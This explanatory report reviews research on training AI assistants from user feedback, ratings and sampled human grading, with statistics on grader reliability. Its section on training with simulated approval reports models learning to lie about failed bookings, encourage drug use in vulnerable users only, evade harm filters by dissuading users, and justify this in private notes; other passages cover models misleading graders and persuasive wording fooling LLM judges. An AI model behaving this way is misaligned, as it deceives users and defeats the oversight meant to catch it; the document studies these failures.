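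None of this proves that the assistant was to blame, because Klarna published no comparison of how people and the assistant handled similar requests. Siemiatkowski was also criticising how the company had organised the work as a whole. The case is little more than a reason to distrust first-month figures.

### What people write when the answer falls short

Customers who write again give more useful feedback because they often explain what was wrong. Cursor already uses a model to check programmers' next messages for dissatisfaction. This indicates whether the answer was satisfactory, but a message such as "label the y-axis" also contains the correction. Researchers disagree about whether a company can train on such corrections.

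In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chats whose users are not much like an airline's customers. LMSYS comes from people testing models on the site now called LM Arena. WildChat comes from people who let researchers keep their conversations in return for free use of GPT models.

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They distinguished praise from four kinds of criticism: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something missing. In the later stages of conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback, almost all of it negative. Most of the LMSYS chats came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, so the true share is probably lower. Satisfied users mostly don't comment, and they rarely give hearts.

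Training on praise would also reinforce harmful answers. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS were attempts to get round the model's safety rules, and the users were congratulating the model on a harmful answer.

The researchers therefore focused on criticism. From each collection, they took 1,000 exchanges in which the user had criticised an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, write two new answers for each, one from the original request alone and one using the criticism. On the LMSYS exchanges, a reward model rated the answer that used the criticism higher only 48% of the time, even when it was given the criticism. When it was given only the original request, the figure was 19%.

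They then trained two small models on 20,000 rewritten answers at a time. The results below are for the WildChat data. MT-Bench is a set of 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench is a set of longer and more detailed requests from real users.

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
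| Random requests, answered afresh | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Criticised requests, answered afresh | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Criticised requests, answered using the criticism | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model. The criticism improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in WildBench requests, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid follows clear instructions less closely.

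Some of the noise may have come from the labelling rather than the users. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to find criticism at this scale. On the conversations they had labelled by hand, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback. A better detector might have produced better training data.

### Feedback that a judge can't see

Don-Yehiya and colleagues had earlier proposed the categories that Liu and colleagues used. In September 2026, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied with *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that the feedback was useful but the automatic graders did not detect its value.

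To test this, they needed answers with known faults. They took OpenAI o3's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about code and maths, and had a model plant one error in each, in four ways. For instance, it might swap cause and effect, or drop the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. The same model wrote the feedback a user might give. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without the feedback.

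With feedback, the large model fixed 96% of the errors, up from 86%. The small model's rate rose from under half to about four-fifths. Telling the models that the answer was wrong, without saying how, raised the rate by 3 to 10 percentage points.

An LLM judge then compared the two revisions. For the large model, it chose the revision made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and called the rest ties. Liu and colleagues had found the same pattern. Don-Yehiya and colleagues next looked only at cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the error and the other did not. The judge chose the fixed revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

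The judge could detect the errors when it compared an original answer with its faulty copy, choosing the original at least 96% of the time. But two full revisions differ in many ways, and the judge tended to reward better style and miss the one wrong fact. It did worst on errors that the large model had been unable to fix alone, presumably because the judge, a related model, also had difficulty with them.

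The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The large model's revisions addressed the user's complaint 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. For the small model, the rates were 53% and 26%. When only the revision made with feedback addressed the complaint, the judge picked it 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one, counting ties as failures.

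These results are weaker than they look. A model that is given a complaint will address it more often, which doesn't prove that the complaint was right. The automatic check also agreed poorly with human annotators on real conversations, with a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors. A kappa of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement.

The disagreement is partly about whether a better answer has to be better for everyone who makes the same request or only for the user who gave the feedback. Suppose someone asks for a pasta recipe and later mentions that it should be vegan. A vegan recipe is better for that person but is no better as an answer to the original request, and a model trained on it may start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed such cases by having a model keep only feedback that would apply to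 anyone asking the same question, which was 48% of the feedback. Liu and colleagues kept all such cases.

The two studies also tested different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed that feedback helps a model correct the answer it just gave, but they didn't train any models. Liu and colleagues did, and an unreliable judge might explain part of their drop on WildBench, though a fall from 51.7 to 31.8 seems too large to attribute to judging alone. A company can reasonably conclude that follow-ups are useful for finding faults, and that it shouldn't rely on an LLM judge for the final decision on whether those faults are fixed. Whether follow-ups make good training data depends more on the method.

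### Turning a follow-up into a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs no rewritten answers, reward model or labels. A model usually answers better once it has seen the user's complaint, so the method shows the model the follow-up message and then measures how this changes the probability of each token in its original answer.

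Let x be the conversation up to the answer, y the answer and o the user's next message. The signal for token number i is

A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ],

where π is the probability the model assigns to the token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. The top of the fraction includes the follow-up and the bottom does not. If the follow-up makes a token less likely, the logarithm is negative and training discourages that token. If it makes the token more likely, training reinforces it.

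In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they asked for only YES or NO. Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before reading the complaint and 0.05 after. The signal for the comma is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training strongly discourages continuing after "YES". If the probability of "YES" itself rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its signal is about +0.05, and training barely changes it. A thumbs-down would have marked the whole answer as bad, including the correct "YES".

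The method also works when follow-ups aren't feedback. If the user's next message asks for 27 × 4, it barely changes the model's assessment of the previous answer, so the signals stay close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected for containing feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, where code checks whether the model followed instructions. The IFEval gain is smaller but more reassuring, because a judge's preferences can't explain it. With randomly chosen conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, and the score on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly.

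The collection originally held about 20,000 conversations. The researchers dropped around 6,000 because the user never wrote a second message, so the model learned most from users who wrote back to complain and nothing from those who were satisfied or gave up after the first reply.

Those people may also be wrong or malicious. The researchers acknowledge that the method can't tell a helpful follow-up from a manipulative one. If a user insists that a correct answer is mistaken and the model tends to give in, the model will rate that answer as less likely after processing the objection, and training will discourage it. This would directly encourage sycophancy. A company could reduce the risk by discarding follow-ups that contradict a verified record, such as a customer's claim to have insurance that the booking doesn't show.

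### Watching the mouse

Mouse and eye movements can help predict which answer a user prefers, even when the user sends no follow-up message. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements, and eye movements through webcams, while 59 paid workers asked 1,336 questions about unfamiliar topics. On about half of the questions, the workers saw two answers side by side and chose the better one. Models given only the text predicted the choice about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the mouse and eye data raised this to 64%, largely because people tend to spend longer on an answer they like and read further into it.

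Mouse data was more useful than eye-tracking data, especially for long answers, which people have to scroll through. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight small models. The average score an LLM judge gave these models rose by 0.12 on a ten-point scale when the predictions used only the text, and by 0.35 when they also used mouse data.

This signal could cover people who never write back, but it measures interest, and the workers knew too little about the topics to catch many errors. It is also a form of surveillance, and the researchers worry that companies will track people without their consent. The experiment doesn't show how people behave when they give up, because the workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic to get paid, so they couldn't leave after seeing one bad answer.

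## Experiments on whether users and buyers reward what helps them

Usage logs record what people did after talking to an assistant, but seldom whether it helped them. Experiments let researchers measure approval and benefit separately, using either real people or language models that play the users. Researchers have mostly used simulated users to study the effects of training on approval, because a model that learns to manipulate them harms nobody. They have used real people to study what earns approval.

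### Training on simulated approval

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o rollback, Williams, Carroll and colleagues published *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied, in four settings, what a model learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations these users liked most and least.

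- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see.
- **Therapy.** The user describes a temptation, such as drug use or theft, and approves if the assistant supports it.
- **Advice.** The user is undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
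- **Politics.** The user's question reveals a political opinion, and the user approves of agreement.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. It encouraged drug use and theft, and left out the drawbacks when advising undecided users. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

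Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users so that harmful replies would often score best, and they concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often real users would reward such replies. But the model quickly found these replies through random variation in its own output, despite its safety training.

Few real users would approve of an assistant encouraging a drug habit, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Background notes gave clues about which kind each user was. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage the habit in those users and give everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the notes didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

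Some invented figures show why training can find such a small group. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 30% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are 20% and 80%. Overall approval is then

honest with everyone: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 30% = 79.0%

encouraging everyone: 0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 90% = 21.4%

encouraging only the vulnerable: 0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 90% = 80.2%.

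Giving harmful replies only to vulnerable users raises overall approval by 1.2 percentage points, which a company could easily miss. But with a vulnerable user, the harmful reply is 60 points more likely to earn approval, so training can reinforce it. Someone who checks 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable users.

### How the remedies failed

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training data into every round, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

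They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best. In the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter is less likely to catch that, and the user may never learn that the booking failed. In the therapy setting, the filter removed much of the bad behaviour from the training data, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

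Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let a trained model write private notes before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice there as good for the user.

Meta's hearts trial and the GPT-4o rollback later provided evidence from real users that supports part of the finding. In another experiment, models trained on paid graders' verdicts learned to mislead the graders. None of this work tested whether models target vulnerable users, so the evidence that they do still comes from simulation.

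### Winning sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the broader idea with different models and a different kind of approval. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions told them to stay faithful to the source. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 audience members who commented on both and chose one. Each audience member had a short biography. (One of the published examples is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.)

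In one training method, the model learned only from the version that most of the audience chose. The other method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. It minimised

loss = −log π(winner | item) − Σ log π(comment i | item, both versions),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a text and the sum covers all 20 audience members. A comment can reveal which part of a pitch worked, while a vote only reveals which pitch won.

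El and Zou measured success by having the simulated audience choose between the trained and untrained models' texts on 1,024 new items, so a 50% success rate means no gain. To measure deception, they had GPT-4o answer a fixed question about each text. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won | Fault measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
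| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Added figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Added figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Added figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Added figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Faults rose in five of the six cases, but mostly from a low level. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the sales result sound worse than it was because the figures come from two different versions of the model. The 6.3% means that Llama won 56.3% of contests after training on winners alone, and that version's misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from the text-feedback version, where misrepresentation rose from about 23 pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

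Deception also can't explain most of the gains. With text feedback, the share of Llama's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points. Even if each of those extra pitches went from a 50% chance of winning to a 100% chance, they would account for only about 0.16 points of a 5.9-point gain. By the same calculation, deception explains at most about a fifth of the gain for Qwen's social media posts. If GPT-4o caught most of the deception, a company could discard the flagged texts and keep most of the benefit, which makes "bargain" a misleading word for the result.

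GPT-4o's check was rough, though. For elections and social media, it looked for numbers or quantitative claims absent from the source. This flags true numbers that the source doesn't include and misses false claims that contain no numbers. For sales, it checked whether the text recommended, justified or minimised unfair or deceptive conduct, which is an odd way to find false product claims. Human labels agreed with the check on 18 of 20 sales pitches, a small sample.

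The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average across both models and both training methods, and populist language in campaign statements rose by 19%. But added figures in campaign statements did not increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

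El and Zou then showed real people pairs of product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama. Asked which would make them more likely to buy, participants chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's preferences well in this case. (The margin of error is wider than the 925 choices suggest, because they came from only 38 people.)

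However, nobody in this study bought or received a product. In one example, the trained model's output describes a watch case as silicone, a claim that isn't in the product description. A sale would reward that claim whether it is true or false, and so would a click, the signal Meta used to train AdLlama.

### How real people rate flattery

Simulated users approve of whatever their designers make them approve of. The risk of training on real approval depends on whether real people also reward unhelpful answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied this using advice about personal conflicts.

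The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often, a figure that seems to be in percentage points. On general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was apparently 48 points higher, or about 87%. These rates count only replies that took an explicit position, which the typical model did on 885 of 3,027 questions. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

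In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

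An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that participants in this experiment also rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. They mentioned its objectivity or fairness about as often as they did for the critical version. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, says in an announcement by Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them, but this general awareness evidently doesn't stop them from mistaking flattery for a fair judgment.

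But the critical version may have deserved its lower ratings. It had instructions to condemn people's actions whatever they had done, and the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were probably in the right. Nobody checked later whether people's relationships got better or worse. All the participants lived in the United States, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called for tests on more diverse groups.

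A later paper, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), included the ordinary assistant that this comparison lacked. It tested GPT-5.4-mini with no instructions, with instructions to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and with instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user argued for wrong answers, the model was accurate 81.9% of the time if told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no instructions, and 8.7% if told to be strongly sycophantic.

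Real participants nevertheless found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests that disagreement loses more approval than extra flattery gains, perhaps because the ordinary model already flatters people enough. But each of the two studies had only about 50 people per version, so they could have missed small differences.

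### Better essays from a less popular assistant

An assistant can also lose approval by making people think. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft Research with 297 people who each wrote two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used an interface with extra panels. Before any drafting, these panels asked what the brief should say, who would read it and what the reader should do afterwards, then helped the user break the task into parts. For the second brief, everyone used an ordinary chat window.

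After the first brief, people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Yet an LLM judge scored their first briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, and their second briefs 0.07 higher. Human raters, who read a sample of 107 briefs, found larger advantages of 0.44 and 0.43 points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the human raters saw the original formatting, including the extra headings that the panels encouraged, while the judge saw plain text.

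The other measurements help explain the low rating.

| | Used panels for first brief | Never used panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load of first brief, out of 10 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Mental load of second brief, out of 10 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Recalled first topic after three days | 65% | 46% |
| Recalled second topic after three days | 54% | 38% |

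The low rating may have been reasonable. The panels made the first brief take 70% longer, and many people would not think a slightly better document was worth the extra time. But participants gave their ratings right after spending that time, when they had received only part of the benefit. On the second brief, those who had used the panels wrote clearer instructions to the AI and produced better work in about the same time. Later still, they also had better recall, though the test only measured whether they could name the topics.

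The participants also had no way to know that their briefs were better than other people's. Kewenig and colleagues note that people often see the benefit of a more demanding tool only when they compare their work with others'. Waiting three days to ask for a rating would not have let the participants make that comparison.

### When a later measurement would change the result

A rating can reflect only what the user knows when giving it. Suppose an assistant that lies about a booking error gets 5 stars at the end of the chat and 1 star on the day of travel. An assistant that admits the error gets 2 stars at first and 4 on the day of travel, because the customer had time to book elsewhere. If the later rating has weight w and the earlier one 1 − w, the lying assistant scores 5 − 4w and the honest one scores 2 + 2w. The honest assistant scores higher only if w is above one half, so a company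 that added a few late ratings to many early ones would still reward the lie.

Among these experiments, the lies about bookings are the clearest case in which a later rating would probably have reversed the result, because travellers eventually discover that they have no ticket. The company could detect these lies immediately, since its log already contains the tool's error message. Talking the user out of the trip would be harder to detect by either method, because the user may remain happy with the decision and the log correctly shows no booking.

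For the sales pitches, it matters which outcome the company records. A purchase is a user outcome, but it happens before the buyer can inspect the product. Returns and complaints come afterwards, so recording them could penalise a false claim about silicone, if the buyer notices and bothers to complain.

Asking users to rate flattering advice later might not show whether it helped, because people who have become more convinced that they were right may still praise the assistant after a month, even if the quarrel has got worse. A better measure might be whether the two people made up, or what the other person thinks of the advice. But reconciliation isn't always the right outcome, and Cheng and colleagues measured only what people intended to do.

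For the writing panels, an outcome measure did reverse the ranking, because the version with lower ratings produced better briefs. Kewenig and colleagues asked about helpfulness only once, so it is unknown whether a later rating would also have reversed it.

Naveed and Fain had 198 people each write two emails, one about an incorrect order and one about noisy neighbours, then revise them with feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. An LLM judge found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. A company that compared only these emails would have had no reason to choose the objective version over the less accurate one that the ratings favoured. The difference in accuracy did appear in tests where a simulated user argued for wrong answers, so an outcome measure is useful only if the assistant's fault affects the result of the task.

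Late measurements also miss many people. Only about half of the participants in the Microsoft experiment answered the survey three days later, even though answering gave them a chance to win £30. Those who had written better first briefs were more likely to respond. If this happened in a live product, late ratings would come disproportionately from people the assistant had worked well for.

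## How reliable sampled human grading is

In the Microsoft writing experiment, users rated the more demanding interface lower, and its advantage appeared only when other people graded the briefs. Graders can notice such an advantage because they read many people's work and judge it all against the same instructions. But a company can afford to grade only a small share of its assistant's conversations. Graders also make mistakes, and an assistant can learn to cause some of them.

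### How a grading programme works

The company first has to choose which conversations to grade. In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the sample's pass rate is a fair estimate for all traffic. But the sample will contain few examples of uncommon requests. Suppose refund requests make up 10% of an airline's conversations, and the assistant handles 70% of them well, compared with 90% of everything else. A random sample of 400 will contain about 40 refund requests, which is only enough to estimate their pass rate to within about 14 percentage points.

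A stratified sample takes a set number of conversations from each group. If the airline grades 200 refund requests and 200 others, the margin for refunds falls to about 6 points. To get the overall pass rate, it must then weight each group by its share of traffic:

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 90% = 88%.

The plain average of the 400 grades would be 80%, which is badly wrong. The margin of error on the overall rate is also 3.8 points, slightly wider than the 3.2 points a random sample would give.

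Meta sampled conversations with its character chatbot to suit training. Nie and colleagues required at least 10% of the sampled conversations to be first turns, because first impressions matter, and let no character supply more than 3%, however popular. This helps the model learn to play many characters, but the sample would need reweighting to estimate average user satisfaction accurately.

The company can also sample suspected failures, such as conversations where a tool returned an error or the customer complained. Graders will find more faults per hour this way. But the pass rate in such a sample is a poor estimate of the pass rate across all conversations, and the company will find only the kinds of fault it thought to look for. To measure what this method misses, the company can grade a random sample of the remaining conversations.

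Graders need written instructions, which Lambert describes as intricate documents that cover corner cases and set priorities. Graders may score one conversation or choose between two. Developers usually prefer choices for training, but a choice doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable, because a grader can prefer one of two wrong answers. Meta's annotators therefore also answered fixed questions, such as whether the reply was a needless refusal or repeated a stock phrase.

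Graders need time before they can apply the instructions consistently. In Lambert's example of a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, the supplier delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than the later ones.

The company must also decide how many people grade each conversation. If several do, it can take the majority verdict or send disagreements to a senior reviewer (adjudication). If each of three graders independently misses a certain fault 20% of the time, the majority misses it about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). But if they miss it because their screen doesn't show the tool log, all three will miss it, and there will be no disagreement to send to the senior reviewer.

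An advantage of sampled grading is that the grader is not the person the assistant was talking to, and so has less reason to enjoy any flattery in the conversation. Lambert mentions that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, since people like to hear their own views confirmed.

### How many conversations are enough

If n randomly chosen conversations have a pass rate p, the 95% margin of error is

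1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 88% of 400 graded conversations pass, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, so the true pass rate is probably between 85% and 91%. That is precise enough to tell a decent assistant from a poor one.

Comparing two versions takes far more work, because the difference between them is usually small and both rates are uncertain. The number of conversations needed for each version is approximately

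n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. Detecting a rise from 88% to 90% takes about 3,800 conversations per version. At ten minutes each, the 7,600 grades would take one person about eight months of full-time work. A rise from 88% to 94% takes only about 350 per version. Many companies that grade a few hundred conversations before each release can therefore detect only large changes, and a result of "no significant difference" tells them little.

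Testing both versions on the same requests reduces the number of grades needed, because both get the same mix of easy and hard requests. If the new version fixes failures on 4% of requests and introduces failures on 2%, the company needs about 1,200 requests, or 2,400 grades, to detect the improvement. This method works best for single replies. In a longer conversation, the customer's second message depends on the assistant's first reply, so the company has to simulate the customer or let the two conversations diverge.

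Random samples are also poor at ruling out rare but serious failures. If graders find no failures in 300 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no failures about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An assistant that handles a million conversations a month could therefore have 10,000 failures a month. If graders miss half of the failures they read, the true rate could be as high as 2%.

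### What agreement between graders shows

A company can check its graders by giving some conversations to two of them. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because graders who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two graders each pass 88% of conversations and agree on 86%. If they graded at random at that pass rate, they would both pass a conversation 77.4% of the time and both fail it 1.4% of the time, so chance agreement is 78.9%. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.789)/(1 − 0.789), or about 0.34. If each had passed half the conversations, the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

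Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are, which makes it hard to compare between projects. Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.82 for the first pair of graders. The same grades can therefore look poor or excellent depending on the statistic. A more useful measure is how often the second grader also fails a conversation that the first has failed, which is only about 42% for this pair.

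None of these statistics measures whether the graders are right. Two graders who miss the same fault still agree, and annotators judging tool results have agreed with one another and been wrong.

Disagreement among annotators can also hide progress. Nie and colleagues had three annotators independently choose the more engaging reply in each pair. They built three sets of training labels from these choices: only the unanimous choices, all choices including conflicting ones, and one randomly selected choice per pair. They trained reward models on each set, then tested how often the models picked the same reply as people. The table gives the results for models that score one reply at a time.

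| Training labels | Accuracy on single-review test labels | Accuracy on unanimous test labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three, conflicts included | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training seems to have achieved almost nothing when measured on the single-review test labels, but the improvement was about 4 points on the unanimous labels. Reward models that compare two replies directly improved by 1.5 to 2.4 points on the single-review labels and by 5 to 6 points on the unanimous labels.

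Nie and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they conclude that repeated review is essential for testing, because unanimous labels require three times as many judgements per pair as single review. For the same money, Meta could have tested on three times as many single-review pairs, and a larger sample makes a small gain easier to detect. If disputed pairs are pure noise and more than a third of all pairs are unanimous, the larger sample would be better. The unanimous pairs are also the easy ones, so testing on them can't show whether the model improved on close calls.

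Models trained on single-review labels did about as well as those trained on unanimous ones, presumably because random disagreements cancel out over many examples. This is encouraging for companies with small budgets, but Nie and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for tasks that need factual precision, where a single careless grader can simply be wrong.

Experts with plenty of time disagree too. *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had experts from 44 occupations compare documents produced by AI models with documents produced by human professionals, without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. A preference for the model scored 1, a tie 0.5 and a preference for the human 0, and the agreement between two experts was 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement averaged 70.8%.

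Random scores would give 50% agreement if wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties, or about 56% if wins, losses and ties were equally common. The experts' agreement with one another was therefore well short of halfway between chance and perfect. OpenAI's automated grader had 65.7% agreement with the experts, 5 points lower than they had with one another. Measured from the 50% baseline, that is about a quarter less agreement. The grader did worse on documents from OpenAI's stronger models, perhaps because it was built on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own work.

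Some of the experts' disagreement was probably about taste. They tended to praise Claude Opus 4.1's documents for their appearance and GPT-5's for accuracy, so an expert who cared more about layout could disagree with one who checked the sums without either making a mistake. Clearer instructions could resolve such disagreements. The grading also wasn't fully blind, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name in its work.

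Averages can still be reliable when individual verdicts are not. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each model on each of 220 tasks. If all the verdicts were independent, a model's win rate would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on each task always matched, the margin would be closer to 7 points. Either margin is small enough to show that a model is approaching the level of the professionals.

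### Correcting for graders' mistakes

Averaging doesn't remove errors that mostly go in one direction. If the company knows how often its graders err, it can correct for this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let a be the chance that graders pass a good conversation and b the chance that they fail a bad one. Then

true pass rate = (observed pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

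If graders pass 97% of good conversations but catch only half of the bad ones, and they pass 88% of the sample, then the share of conversations that are actually good is (0.88 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.97 + 0.5 − 1), or about 81%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because dividing by 0.47 widens a margin of error of 3.2 points to 6.8. Before correction, a real improvement of 2 points looks like less than 1, so detecting it takes about four and a half times as many grades.

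The company also has to estimate a and b, which it can do by having specialists with full access to the logs regrade some conversations without a time limit. But bad conversations are scarce, and if the estimate of b is based on only 50 of them, it could be off by 14 points either way. The corrected pass rate could then be anywhere from 73% to 85%, before allowing for other uncertainty.

A small human sample can correct an LLM judge in a similar way. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. The judge grades everything, people grade a random sample, and

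estimate = judge's pass rate on everything + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate) on the sample.

Suppose an automated judge passes 91% of 20,000 conversations. People grade 400 of them and pass 352, while the judge passes 364 of the same 400. The judge's pass rate is 3 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 20,000 is 88%. If the judge and the people disagreed on only 16 of the 400, the margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.2 from the 400 human grades alone. Reaching 2.0 points with only human grades would take about 1,000 of them.

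The gain depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If they disagree on more than about one conversation in ten, this basic version is less precise than ignoring the judge, though later versions give an unreliable judge less weight. The human graders' errors also affect the result, because the method treats their verdicts as correct.

Each new version of the assistant needs a fresh human sample, because the judge's errors may change with the assistant's writing. *Can You Trick the Grader? (2025)* added persuasive language to wrong solutions from six sets of maths problems. All 14 LLM judges tested were susceptible and often gave the wrong solutions higher scores. If an assistant learned to write this way, its score from the judge would rise, and a correction based on the previous version's human sample would be too small.

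### Confident wording

Human graders can also give too little weight to factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in models' answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered them much less, presumably because graders have to check facts but can see a refusal at a glance. Crowdworkers also agreed more about refusals (Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) than about factual errors (0.64).

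Asking directly about facts did not fully solve the problem. The researchers had models write some answers assertively and others cautiously, then checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones. The cautious answers contained fewer, as they tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

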